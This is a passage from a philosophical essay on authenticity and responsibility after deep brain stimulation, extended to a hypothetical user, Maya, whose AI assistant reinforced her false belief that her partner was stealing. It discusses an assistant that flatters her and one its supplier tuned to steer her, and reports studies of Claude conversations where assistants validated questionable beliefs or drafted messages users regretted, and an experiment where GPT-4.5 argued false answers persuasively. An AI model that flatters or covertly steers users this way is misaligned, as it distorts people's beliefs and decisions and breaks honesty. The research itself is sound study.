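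Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu give an example that shows how serious this problem is, although they use it for a different purpose. Stimulation sometimes makes patients apathetic. An apathetic patient might say she is happy to continue the treatment because she no longer cares about what she has lost. Her endorsement of her condition would then be a symptom of it. DeGrazia could answer that the patient would find the influence alienating if she reflected carefully. But she would have to reflect while apathetic, and might not mind the influence then.

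### Does a person's past matter?

A person's present endorsement can be compared with what she used to care about, but Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill deny that this test is required. They think authenticity can be judged at a single time, without reference to a person's history. If someone has had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for decades, more obsessions and compulsions would fit her life story best, yet she might be more truly herself without them. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a "Threat" to Neurosurgical Patients?* (Nyholm, 2017) summarises their view as the claim that a person's idea of her true self depends on what she values.

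This is an attractive view of patients such as Adrian, who had no adult life without the disorder to return to. But it makes Erler and Hope's objection harder to answer. If only a person's present values count, we have nothing to check them against when we doubt them.

Nyholm and O'Neill suggest that if a patient's values shift between states of mind, and only her values in one state fall within the range that most people regard as reasonable, that is some reason to think those values are more truly hers. Pugh and colleagues reply that this lets other people's values decide who someone is. They cite John Stuart Mill, who thought that a person's way of life is best for her because it is her own, and they warn that doctors could override patients' decisions for the patients' own good while claiming to respect their true selves.

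Newman's research makes that warning more pressing, since observers already tend to see the traits they like as the real person. Nyholm and O'Neill replied to their critics in *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value* (2017), which has the same main title as the critics' paper. They advised families to let patients work out for themselves what shared values mean to them, because having values imposed from outside can be alienating. This advice is sensible, but it does not explain why a common value is more likely than an unusual one to be a particular patient's own.

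Pugh and colleagues argue that authenticity depends on coherence over time. In their view, a person values something when she believes it is good and sees reasons to pursue it, and her true self consists of those values and rational beliefs that fit together. They take this idea from the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom, who argued that such values and beliefs tend to last because reasons support them, and that a person can defend them and feels comfortable owning them.

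On this view, a person can change a great deal, provided that she can make sense of the change through values she already held. Scrooge passes this test even if he really had been a miser. The ghosts showed him that he would die alone and despised, and he already cared about avoiding that. Pugh and colleagues compare such a change to rebuilding a raft at sea. The crew can eventually replace every plank, but they need other planks to stand on while they replace each one.

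Electrical stimulation can change what a person wants without giving her a reason to want it, so the new preference will often fail this test. It can pass if she wanted the change. A woman with anorexia might choose deep brain stimulation because she wishes to stop wanting to be thin. If it works, she can understand her new attitude as something she set out to achieve, although she did not reason her way to it. The Dutch man's consent was different, because he accepted mania as a side effect of the treatment that let him move. His decision explains why he was manic, but it does not make the wishes he had while manic his own.

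Coherence over time withstands Erler and Hope's objection better than endorsement alone does, because it tests a person's present attitude against values that the suspect influence did not produce. The apathetic patient's contentment fails this test because it conflicts with what she cared about before surgery, and perhaps with what she says when the stimulation is off.

Pugh and colleagues accept that some cases remain hard. A person who has had anorexia for many years may have built a coherent life around it, and they allow that her desire to be thin could be authentic. Another person may have two coherent sets of values and no neutral standpoint from which to choose between them. They offer no easy answer to this, and it is unclear whether any theory could.

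False beliefs are a more serious problem for the theory. Suppose the ghosts had invented the scene of Scrooge's lonely death. He would have reformed for the same reasons, and the change would have made just as much sense to him. We cannot learn from his older values whether the ghosts were honest. Pugh and colleagues require a person's beliefs to be rational, which rules out wild ones, but a rational person can be fooled by a good forgery. Their theory is therefore better for detecting influences that bypass reasoning, as an electrode might, than those that supply false information, as a conversation might.

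### Whether other people help decide

Other people might notice when someone is being deceived, as someone who knew Scrooge well might have noticed that the ghosts were lying. Baylis gives other people a larger role than the theories above do, because she thinks relationships partly form a person's identity. Each person tells a story about who she is, and other people accept, reject or revise it. Her identity lies in the balance between how she sees herself and how they see her.

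Baylis built on the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who set two conditions for a life story to form someone's identity. The person must be able to explain why she acts and feels as she does, and the story must fit the basic facts and be open to correction. Schechtman worried that a patient receiving deep brain stimulation could not explain a motive that came straight from the electrode. Baylis answered that the patient's consent to the treatment could serve as the explanation. Baylis also pointed out that if every disruption to a life story threatens identity, then illness does too, and it becomes trivial to say that deep brain stimulation does.

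Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) make a similar point in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of deep brain stimulation in psychiatry. They point out that divorce or the death of a spouse forces many people to revise their idea of who they are, and that nobody thinks this is wrong in itself. They say we should ask whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating. That is a good question for a doctor, but the answer does not settle whether the change is authentic.

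Other people can notice changes that a patient has missed, such as new recklessness. But Pugh argues that if their judgement carries too much weight, a dispute about whether a desire is really the patient's may turn into a dispute about whether it is good. A woman who leaves a strict religious community may find that no one there accepts her new account of herself, but it would be perverse to conclude from this that her doubts are not her own.

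### Was Maya's distrust her own?

Maya already suspected her partner when she first described him to the AI assistant, and after six weeks she was convinced. Suppose she was equally convinced in all three variants of the case: where the assistant offered both sides, where it flattered her without anyone intending it to, and where its supplier had tuned it to push her towards moving the money.

| Theory | Was the distrust hers? | Does it matter how the assistant behaved? |
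|---|---|---|
| Fixed true self | Yes, if she is wary by nature | No |
| Wholehearted endorsement (Frankfurt) | Yes, because she stood behind it | No |
| Endorsement without alienating influence (DeGrazia) | Yes, unless she would disown the way she came to it | Yes |
| Values at a single time (Nyholm and O'Neill) | Yes, if it expressed what she valued at the time | No |
| Coherence over time (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu) | Yes, if it fitted her older values and her beliefs were rational | Yes, because it affected her evidence |
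| Relational identity (Baylis) | Unsettled until people who know her respond | Only if it affected her dealings with them |

DeGrazia's theory separates the three variants most clearly. If Maya learned that the supplier had tuned the assistant to earn a fee, she would almost certainly disown the conviction it gave her. She would have no such complaint about an assistant that had warned her it had heard only her side. Flattery is harder to judge, because she might be angry that the assistant had told her what she wanted to hear, or she might not mind, because her friends do the same. The answer depends on what Maya would find alienating, so two users could have the same conversation and only one of them come away with a preference that counts as her own.

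Coherence over time gives a stranger result. On a strict reading, the theory makes Maya's distrust less authentic in the variant where she most clearly reached it by herself. She had always cared about the shop, so her distrust fits her older values in every variant, but the variants differ in how reasonable her belief was. When the assistant offered innocent explanations and suggested going through the books with her partner, she ignored good reason to doubt that he was stealing. Her belief was arguably less rational than if a seemingly competent adviser had told her she was right. It seems wrong to call her distrust less authentic for that reason, because people's unreasonable suspicions are often very characteristic of them.

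On the relational theory, other people help to shape Maya's identity, so it matters that she left out her partner's explanations. For six weeks she told her story mainly to the assistant, which accepted what she said except in the variant where it offered both sides. If the assistant counts as one of the others who shape her identity, then a user could get as much confirmation of her story as she liked. More plausibly, it does not count, since its only information about the people in her life came from her. In that case, nobody who could have contradicted Maya's view of herself as a wronged partner had yet tested it.

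The outcome may influence people who hear about the case later. Because the accusation was false, Maya's friends may say that she was not herself and blame the assistant. If her partner had been stealing, the same friends might have praised her instincts. Nobody has tested this on cases like hers, but Newman's findings suggest it.

The theories disagree partly because they were developed to explain desires and values, and Maya's values may not have changed. She wanted an honest partner and a solvent shop before and after the six weeks. The change was mainly in her belief about one man, which led her to want to move the money. In the variant with the tuned assistant, we can say she acted on her own values while someone else corrupted her information. Her decision could then be authentic in one sense but not autonomous, because manipulation undermines autonomy even when it doesn't change a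 person's values.

This difference also affects how we could check. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) propose asking patients with deep brain stimulation about future treatment twice, once with the current on and once with it off. In their invented example, Ruth has bowel cancer and is competent in both states. With the current on, her mood is low and she does not want a demanding operation that might prolong her life, but with it off she feels able to face the operation. If a patient gives the same answer both times, Meier and D'Sa treat that answer as free of the stimulation's influence. If the answers differ, someone still has to work out which one to follow.

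If Maya stopped using the assistant for a fortnight, she would still believe that her partner was a thief, because a belief does not disappear when the conversation that produced it ends. To find out whether her distrust would survive, she would need to hear the evidence that she and the assistant had left out.

### Could the assistant become part of the user's mind?

So far we have treated the assistant as something outside Maya. Some philosophers would question this, at least for a user who relies on an assistant constantly. According to the extended mind thesis, an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind if she uses it in the right way. If an assistant qualified, its reasoning would be the user's own, and it would make little sense to complain that her conclusions came from outside her.

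In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) consider the worry that people who outsource their thinking live less authentically. They see nothing to criticise if Theodore, an imagined man, lets a trusted adviser, human or artificial, manage his retirement savings because he would rather spend his time on other things. But they think someone who always deferred to an AI adviser on weighty moral questions, and could only repeat its reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of themselves.

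The extended mind thesis offers a way to deny this. Andy Clark, one of its original proponents, set three conditions for counting an outside resource as part of a person's mind. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, the person must accept its information more or less automatically, and the information must be easy to get when needed. If Theodore carries his moral adviser everywhere on his phone and always accepts its advice automatically, he seems to meet all three. On this view, the adviser's ethical reasoning is part of his own.

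Erler and Müller point out that this reply depends entirely on a controversial thesis. The second condition also has the awkward consequence that the less a user thinks about an assistant's advice, the stronger her claim that its conclusions are her own. If she stops to question the advice, she does not accept it automatically, so it stays outside her mind.

Even if we accept the thesis and count the assistant as part of Theodore's mind, its conclusions may not be authentic expressions of his values. Every account of authenticity discussed here assumes that some of what goes on in a person's mind may not be truly hers. For example, a compulsion to wash one's hands is part of a person's mind on any theory, yet many patients regard it as alien.

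Users also do not control an assistant the way they control a notebook, since its supplier can alter it overnight. The extended mind thesis would therefore make Maya's case worse if the supplier tuned the assistant for profit. The supplier would be interfering directly with part of her mind, which is closer to hijacking a brain implant than to giving her bad advice. Maya probably did not meet Clark's conditions anyway, since she had used the assistant on this subject for only six weeks and chose what to tell it.

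Erler and Müller prefer the simpler reply that an AI adviser need not replace a person's reasoning. It could ask questions that help her work out a better view for herself, and she could reject its recommendations or accept them only after weighing the reasons. Maya had similar help when the assistant offered both sides, and although she thought the matter through for herself, she still accused an innocent man.

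## Is a person responsible for acting on desires that someone else caused?

Deciding whether Maya's distrust of her business partner was authentic would not fully settle whether she is to blame for accusing him. A mild man who hits someone in a rage can deserve blame even though the act was out of character. We may also hesitate to blame someone for acting on a desire that another person secretly put in her head, even if she wholeheartedly embraces it. Philosophers have examined this hesitation through thought experiments about people who wake up with new values, and a few have applied the results to patients with deep brain stimulation (DBS).

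### A kind woman with a killer's values

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses two characters from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals but had reservations about it, so he freely set out to get rid of those reservations and succeeded. He has now stalked and killed a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth when she went to bed. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased her values and implanted Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, but it fits her new values, and she sees no good reason to resist it as long as she can get away with the killing. She kills him that afternoon.

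When they kill, Sally and Chuck have similar values and a similar ability to think about what they are doing. Many people would still blame Chuck and excuse Sally.

Structural theories cannot account for this difference, because they make responsibility depend only on how a person's mind is arranged at the time of the act. Harry Frankfurt, who tested desires by whether the person endorses them, accepted this consequence and held that the origin of someone's motives makes no difference to how freely she acts. Sally endorses her desire, so on his view she is as responsible as Chuck.

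Other philosophers ask whether a person is reasons-responsive, meaning able to recognise reasons for acting differently and to act on them. A shoplifter who would put the goods back if he saw a guard has more of this capacity than one whose compulsion would make him steal in front of the guard. Sally has some of this capacity too, since she would have spared George if she had expected to be caught.

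In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza added a historical condition. They looked at the mechanism behind an act, which is the process that actually produces it, such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism must respond to reasons, which means that the person must recognise an intelligible pattern of reasons, some of them moral, and would act differently for at least one good reason to do so. The mechanism must also be the person's own, and people make it their own by taking responsibility for it. A child does this while growing up, as she learns that her choices affect the world, accepts that other people may fairly resent or thank her for them, and has good evidence for both beliefs.

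Sally took responsibility for the way she used to deliberate, but the psychologists replaced it overnight, so she fails the ownership condition. It is less clear how long she would have to live with her new values before the process behind them became hers.

Mele also thinks that history matters, but his test for excusing someone is deliberately narrow. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* (De Marco, 2019) explains its three conditions. First, the person must act on values she acquired very recently, through a change that bypassed her ability to assess and revise her values. Second, her old values, for which she was responsible, would have kept her from even wanting to do such a thing. Third, either she could not have chosen differently, or only other implanted values could have led her to do so.

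Sally plausibly meets these conditions. A patient who used to bet a little on horses and gambles heavily after DBS does not, because his old values never ruled out gambling. Failing to meet the conditions doesn't make him fully to blame. Mele's test covers only extreme cases, so it can't be used to decide how responsible he is, or how responsible most real patients are.

### Would the same excuse cover everyone?

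The philosopher Derk Pereboom used thought experiments about manipulated people to argue that nobody deserves blame in the sense philosophers call basic desert. *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains this as deserving blame just for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not the blame would do any good. Pereboom's argument concerns determinism, the idea that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. It uses four cases in which a Professor Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons.

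1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain remotely. Just before he thinks about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and he decides to kill White. He would not have decided this without the button.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum in advance to reason and act as they intended.
3. Plum grew up in a selfish society that gave him the same tendencies.
4. Plum acquired the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, and nobody manipulated him.

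Plum passes the usual tests in every case, since he responds to reasons and endorses what he wants. Pereboom expects us to excuse him in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next affects responsibility, so we must excuse Plum in Case 4 too. He says the best explanation for all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined the decision. In a deterministic world, that is true of everybody's decisions. Pereboom also rejects theories that say undetermined choices make people responsible, and concludes that nobody is ever responsible in this sense.

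McKenna (2008), in *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, took the cases in the opposite order. McKenna argued that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary man in Case 4 is responsible, so she should withhold judgement about him. If the differences between the cases don't matter, she should also withhold judgement about the man whose brain the neuroscientists control, and accept that he may be responsible. In support, McKenna pointed out that we still praise and blame real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts say they have.

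McKenna's reply blocks Pereboom's conclusion but doesn't establish the opposite one. Both accept that the neighbouring cases are alike, so their dispute is about whether we are surer of our judgment in Case 1 or in Case 4. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, rejects the comparison, arguing that direct manipulation of the kind in Case 1 undermines Plum's capacity to act intentionally. If so, we may excuse Plum in Case 1 without having to excuse people who act intentionally in the ordinary way.

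We can learn something from cases of manipulation without deciding whether determinism excuses everyone. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a kind woman whom manipulators change much as they changed Sally, but in a world that is not deterministic. She might kill a neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious, and nothing determines in advance which will happen. She kills one of the twins. If she still seems blameless, we are probably excusing her because of what the manipulators did, not because of determinism.

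Cyr, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, takes a middle position. He thinks a person whose mind has the right structure is responsible for what she does, but less so if her character was a matter of luck. If a despicable man had a religious experience, found himself with new values and did a good deed, Cyr would give him some credit, but much less than someone who had worked to become good. On his view, people have less control over their acts when they had no control over the character behind them, and they gain control by examining and reshaping their values over the years. This is convincing about the convert but harder to accept about Sally, because it implies that she deserves some blame for George's death.

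Zawadzki (2023), in *Is punishment backward?*, sides with Pereboom and asks what should happen to DBS patients who commit crimes. Instead of asking what they deserve, he would treat dangerous patients somewhat like carriers of a dangerous disease, whom we may quarantine although they have done nothing wrong. Any restriction must answer a real threat and be the mildest that works, which for many patients might be a change to the implant's settings. Even without asking what patients deserve, Zawadzki would still assess how stimulation has affected their self-control and grasp of reasons, because this helps show which treatment or restriction would work.

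### Blame and deep brain stimulation

Laura Klaming and Pim Haselager, in *Did My Brain Implant Make Me Do It?* (2013), connect responsibility with psychological continuity, the links of memory, belief and character between a person's past and present. They discuss a man who received deep brain stimulation (DBS) for severe tics. When his doctors increased the current, he crouched in a corner, spoke in a childish voice and kicked at anyone who approached, because he was afraid they would throw him in the basement. He recovered when the doctors reduced the current, but could not remember exactly what had happened.

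Klaming and Haselager described this as an "alternate identity state". If a break in continuity is deep enough, it is unclear whether we can fairly blame the recovered patient for what he did during it. The break also affects his treatment, because a man who believes he is a child in danger isn't competent to decide whether the stimulation should continue.

Roskies (2015), in *Agency and intervention*, suggests a simpler description, that the current gave him irrational beliefs. This would excuse the kicking whether or not he had become someone else. Holmen (2022), in *A Note on Psychological Continuity Theories of Identity and Neurointerventions*, gives another reason to be wary of relying on identity. Some philosophers fear that a swift and radical change to a person's mind could end that person's existence, but Holmen argues that the same changes can be made without this result. Two patients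 could then be equally unable to control their tempers although only one had suffered a break in identity, and it would be odd to excuse only that one.

Roskies argues that an intervention threatens responsibility only through its effects on a person's capacities. She imagines Harry, who can make decisions but cannot carry them out because a connection in his brain is damaged. A neuroscientist detects each decision on one side of the damage and sends a pulse to the other side so Harry can act. Harry is fully responsible for what he then does, even though every act depends on the neuroscientist.

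To assess less benign interventions, Roskies asks whether the person acted for reasons, formed his beliefs rationally, endorsed his desires and could have restrained himself. DBS may improve some of these capacities and damage others. She also asks whether the intention arose in the normal way or the intervention "brutely caused" it. She needs this question about the intention's history because without it she would have trouble excusing Sally, who could still reason, plan and restrain herself.

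In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Historicism, and Moral Responsibility*, Sharp and Wasserman (2016) also discuss people whose capacities remain intact. In one of their examples, Jane has devoted her life to relieving poverty. While she is under anaesthetic for an operation, a neurosurgeon secretly implants miserly desires and makes her approve of them. She wakes up thinking that her generosity was a mistake.

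On their "history-sensitive reflection view", a person is fully responsible for acting on a trait only if she is competent and would not feel alienated from the trait after reflecting at length, and without distortion, on how she came to have it. She is alienated from a trait if she feels and judges that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. DeGrazia's theory of authenticity uses a similar test, but on this view the result affects blame. If a patient would reject his urge to gamble once he understood that the current had caused it, he is not fully responsible for gambling.

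Sharp and Wasserman defended this view against a relational one, on which a manipulated person is excused because of her relation to whoever manipulated her. They pointed out that a natural force could replace the manipulator. If Jane had turned miserly after passing through a strange electromagnetic field in the Bermuda Triangle, she would seem just as excusable. This matters for real patients because a surgeon who treats a tremor doesn't intend to turn the patient into a gambler. If an excuse required a manipulator, the patient would have no excuse.

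De Marco agrees that no manipulator is needed, but thinks Sharp and Wasserman have overlooked a person's control over her own mental life. In his variation on Jane's case, the surgeon implants the same miserliness in Sadie and also weakens her dislike of having her desires implanted. Sadie can still reject her miserliness, and she might resent the operation, but she would not feel alienated from the result. She therefore passes Sharp and Wasserman's test. Yet she seems no more responsible than Jane, because the surgeon has also altered the attitudes she would use to judge the change.

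For De Marco, the problem is that the change bypassed Sadie's capacity to assess and revise her own values. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* illustrates bypassing with three ways to make someone believe that the Earth is flat. A speaker can argue for it aloud. An electrode can stimulate the brain's hearing area so that the person hears the same words without any sound. An electrode can also stimulate the brain so that the person believes the Earth is flat without ever considering the idea. Only the third method bypasses the person's reasoning. In the second, the person can still judge the words, even though an electrode produced them.

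Sharp and Wasserman object that bypassing theories excuse too much, because everyone has some attitudes they never chose or examined, and we still blame people for acting on them. De Marco replies that bypassing doesn't always excuse people, as Mele explicitly said. It does so only after certain kinds of change, such as a radical one that the person neither knew about nor agreed to. De Marco also suggests that Sadie could become as responsible as any other miser if she examined her miserliness in the light of attitudes she held before the operation, and accepted it.

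This makes the two theories' judgments about actual patients more similar. Janet, the Dutch patient who became more outspoken, thought that even the changes she disliked showed who she really was. If she still thinks so after careful reflection, Sharp and Wasserman have no reason to excuse a rude remark she makes to a friend. De Marco might excuse a remark made in the first days of stimulation, but not one made a year later if Janet had by then weighed the change against her older values.

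Stimulation can also remove motives, as when patients become apathetic. In *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, De Marco (2021) argues that some historical theories need revising because they cover only how a person acquired the attitudes she acts on. Suppose stimulation makes a father apathetic and he stops visiting his sick son. His wish to stay at home may be an old one that everyone shares, but the stimulation removed the concern that used to outweigh it. A theory that covers only the wish would leave out this change.

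### Answering for an earlier choice

A person who could not help what they did may still be to blame for getting into that condition, like a driver who feels herself nodding off and keeps driving. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for holding a person responsible for a later act because of an earlier free choice that led to it. Legal rules on prior fault use a similar idea. Most arguments about manipulation set tracing aside because the people in them, such as Sally and Jane, made no such choice. Patients who receive deep brain stimulation (DBS), however, usually agree to their treatment, so tracing may apply to them.

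Tracing works only if the earlier choice was free and the person could have foreseen roughly what would follow. The choice must also have been wrong or careless, or there is no blame to carry forward.

Karl and Lucas are two hypothetical men with Parkinson's disease. Deep brain stimulation gives each of them an urge to gamble that he cannot control, and each loses the savings he shares with his wife. Karl's doctors had warned him that this might happen and told him to report any new urge and let his wife manage the money. He agreed but did neither. Lucas's doctors never mentioned gambling.

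Neither man is directly responsible for placing the bets, because neither could stop himself. Karl is also not at fault for having the operation, because he accepted a modest risk to treat a crippling disease. But he was careless to keep control of the savings after the warning about gambling. He is to blame for that and for the loss it allowed, though less than a man who gambled the money away with a clear head. If the stimulation had instead made him violent, that warning would not have made him responsible for the violence.

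Lucas made no earlier choice that could justify blaming him. He consented to DBS, but he could not have guarded against a danger he knew nothing about. If anyone is at fault, it is whoever should have warned him.

But his excuse may not last. Suppose that after the first losses his doctors reduce the current, the urge fades, and they explain what caused it. Lucas then asks them to turn the current back up because he walked better at the higher setting, and he keeps his bank card. He now knows as much as Karl did, so if he loses more money, he will be to blame in the same way.

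The decision to keep an implant switched on is harder to judge when the patient makes it under stimulation. If Karl's new urge also makes gambling seem harmless, his failure to report the urge may be another symptom. We should therefore trace his responsibility to choices he made before the stimulation affected his judgement, or while the stimulation was reduced.

The Dutch man who chose mania over being bedridden made his choice with the stimulation off and knew what would follow. If we trace responsibility back to that choice, he is answerable for being manic. In Kraemer's account, which Richter quotes, he was not accountable while the stimulation was on. Both can be true. His choice was reasonable, because his only alternative was to lose most of his movement and he agreed to live on a ward where staff could limit the harm he did. The choice therefore gives us no ground to blame him for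 what the mania made him do.

### Which facts affect blame?

A change that bypasses someone's reasoning can reduce her responsibility, especially if it is large and conflicts with values she had made her own. How much depends partly on whether she has had a chance to reflect on the change. Sally had only a few hours to do so before she killed George. But time helps only if a person still has enough of her older values to reflect with, and someone who has been made apathetic may not.

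Foresight and consent are easy to confuse. Lucas consented to DBS without foreseeing that he would gamble. A prisoner whose doctors medicate him against his will may foresee exactly how the drug will affect him. That doesn't make him responsible for the change in his mind, though he might be at fault if he ignored an easy precaution, such as warning his cellmate. Karl had foresight and also consented, so we can expect more of him than of the prisoner or Lucas.

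A person who knows what has changed her and chooses not to undo it, when she easily could, becomes partly responsible for staying that way. Roskies reports that the side effects of deep brain stimulation (DBS) typically disappear when the stimulation stops. But stopping it can bring back the symptoms of the disease, and demanding that a patient give up the ability to walk is harder to justify than demanding that he give up his bank card.

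Sally's responsibility does not depend on whether somebody intended the change. A storm that gave her a killer's values would excuse her as much as the psychologists' intervention does. Their intention makes them guilty of George's death, but their guilt does not by itself reduce hers. Two people can each be fully to blame for the same act, as when one man hires another to commit a murder. The psychologists' guilt and Sally's innocence therefore need separate arguments. The same would be true of the guilt of a supplier who tuned Maya's assistant and any excuse Maya might have.

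## How strongly do AI assistants influence what people decide?

AI assistants have far less power over people than the psychologists who could give Sally any values they liked. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much influence assistants have. Some study records of real conversations, which show what people ask for and how they respond, but seldom what they would have done without the assistant. Others run experiments that give people different kinds of help. These can show that an assistant caused a change, but usually only on a task the researchers chose and over a short time.

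### Distortion in 1.5 million conversations

The main study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, two of the four from Anthropic. They analysed 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. In the study, people count as disempowered to the extent that they held false beliefs about their situation, made value judgements that did not reflect their own values, or acted in ways that did not fit those values.

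They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland, which is reality distortion. She might know the facts but come under pressure to put economic needs ahead of the environment, against her own values, which is value judgement distortion. Or, short of time, she might ask the assistant to write a public comment and submit it even though it misstates her position. This is action distortion, which can happen even when her beliefs and values are intact.

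Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues instead rated conversations for disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. The ratings were none, mild, moderate and severe. The table condenses their descriptions of the moderate and severe levels and gives rates from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe | Rate of severe cases |
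|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant validates questionable beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks it to judge right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

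Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three types, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Mild potential for each type appeared in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations.

AI models rated the conversations so that no researcher had to read a particular person's conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the remaining 110,233. Software grouped similar conversations and wrote a summary of each group.

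To check Opus's ratings, one person scored 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus gave the same score 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one, so the severe rates are rough. In a separate test, Haiku wrongly excluded about 12% of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential.

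The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%). The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall figures are therefore low partly because many people use Claude to write code. Potential was also higher when users were in distress, were attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority.

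Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often it agreed with what the user already suspected, or gave confident answers to questions nobody could answer with certainty. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Users usually asked for this confirmation and built on it, and their claims tended to grow during the conversation. Maya's six weeks of reporting her partner's odd receipts would fit this pattern.

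### From potential to detected harm

A conversation with high potential may do no harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what she understands about her illness, but normally uses this position for her benefit. For values and actions, the scale mostly measures how much the user hands over to the assistant. Someone who takes all her moral questions to an assistant could get a severe rating even if the answers were excellent and she would have agreed with them after long reflection.

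The researchers therefore also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They detected actual distortion of belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of action in 0.018% (about 270), but none of values. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, about ten times the number with detected belief distortion. About 13,200 had moderate or severe potential for action distortion, about fifty times the number with detected action distortion.

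These rates are low, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. If people had 100 million conversations a day with an assistant, the researchers' illustrative figure, the same rates would produce about 48,000 detected distortions of belief and 18,000 of action every day. Other assistants may have quite different rates, because they behave differently and attract different users.

Sharma and colleagues regard the detected figures as a lower bound because they could find harm only if it was visible in the same conversation. A user who sends a letter on Claude's advice and regrets it a month later has no particular reason to go back and say so. Someone who still believes a falsehood will not report it as one, and most users with detected false beliefs expressed no regret.

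The lower bound holds only if false alarms are rare, and the researchers checked this lightly. They adjusted their instructions to the model until its labels matched theirs on a handful of clear examples. The model then checked for actual distortion in every conversation with at least moderate potential for it, between 13,000 and 28,000 conversations. False alarms in just 1% of them would add up to between 130 and 280 cases, about as many as all the detected distortions of action.

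In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. Their reactions come close to the complaint that a decision was not really one's own. The software summarized them with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which illustrate what users said but may not be anyone's exact words.

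Many of these messages had ended in rejection, a worse quarrel or the other person blocking the user. These outcomes may have prompted some of the regret, so regret is an imperfect sign that an act was inauthentic.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of the conversations that worried the researchers, those with moderate or severe potential, more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values, but it stayed above average when she had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it, presumably because she did not know it was false.

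The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves a rating had changed. Users' approval matters because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

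### What people believe

Conversation records cannot show whether users would have formed the same false beliefs without Claude. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In the first of their four experiments, 123 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

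After each conversation, the students answered again and then learned the correct answer. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Students switched to its answer 79% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance given how unsure they were. Those who had just seen it get all four questions wrong still switched 61% of the time.

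The assistant was no less persuasive when its answer was false. Students could tell how often it had been wrong but not why, and they thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have deceived them deliberately. The last question was always one they had felt unsure about, which made them easier to persuade. They also had nothing to lose by being wrong, unlike someone deciding whether to accuse a business partner.

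People judged the assistant better when they learned the right answers. In the series' summary figures, which cover questions people felt surer about, people who got this feedback followed a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. People who ask about a marriage or a career usually lack such feedback when they decide, and may learn whether the advice was right only years later or never.

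The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and people followed the AI more often (83% versus 65%). The human advisers were other participants, so the experiment did not test how an assistant compares with a doctor or a close friend. Conversation also persuaded people more than simply stating the answer. Even a bare answer can have a large effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and they changed their answer on 33% of the trials where a simple AI classifier gave a different one.

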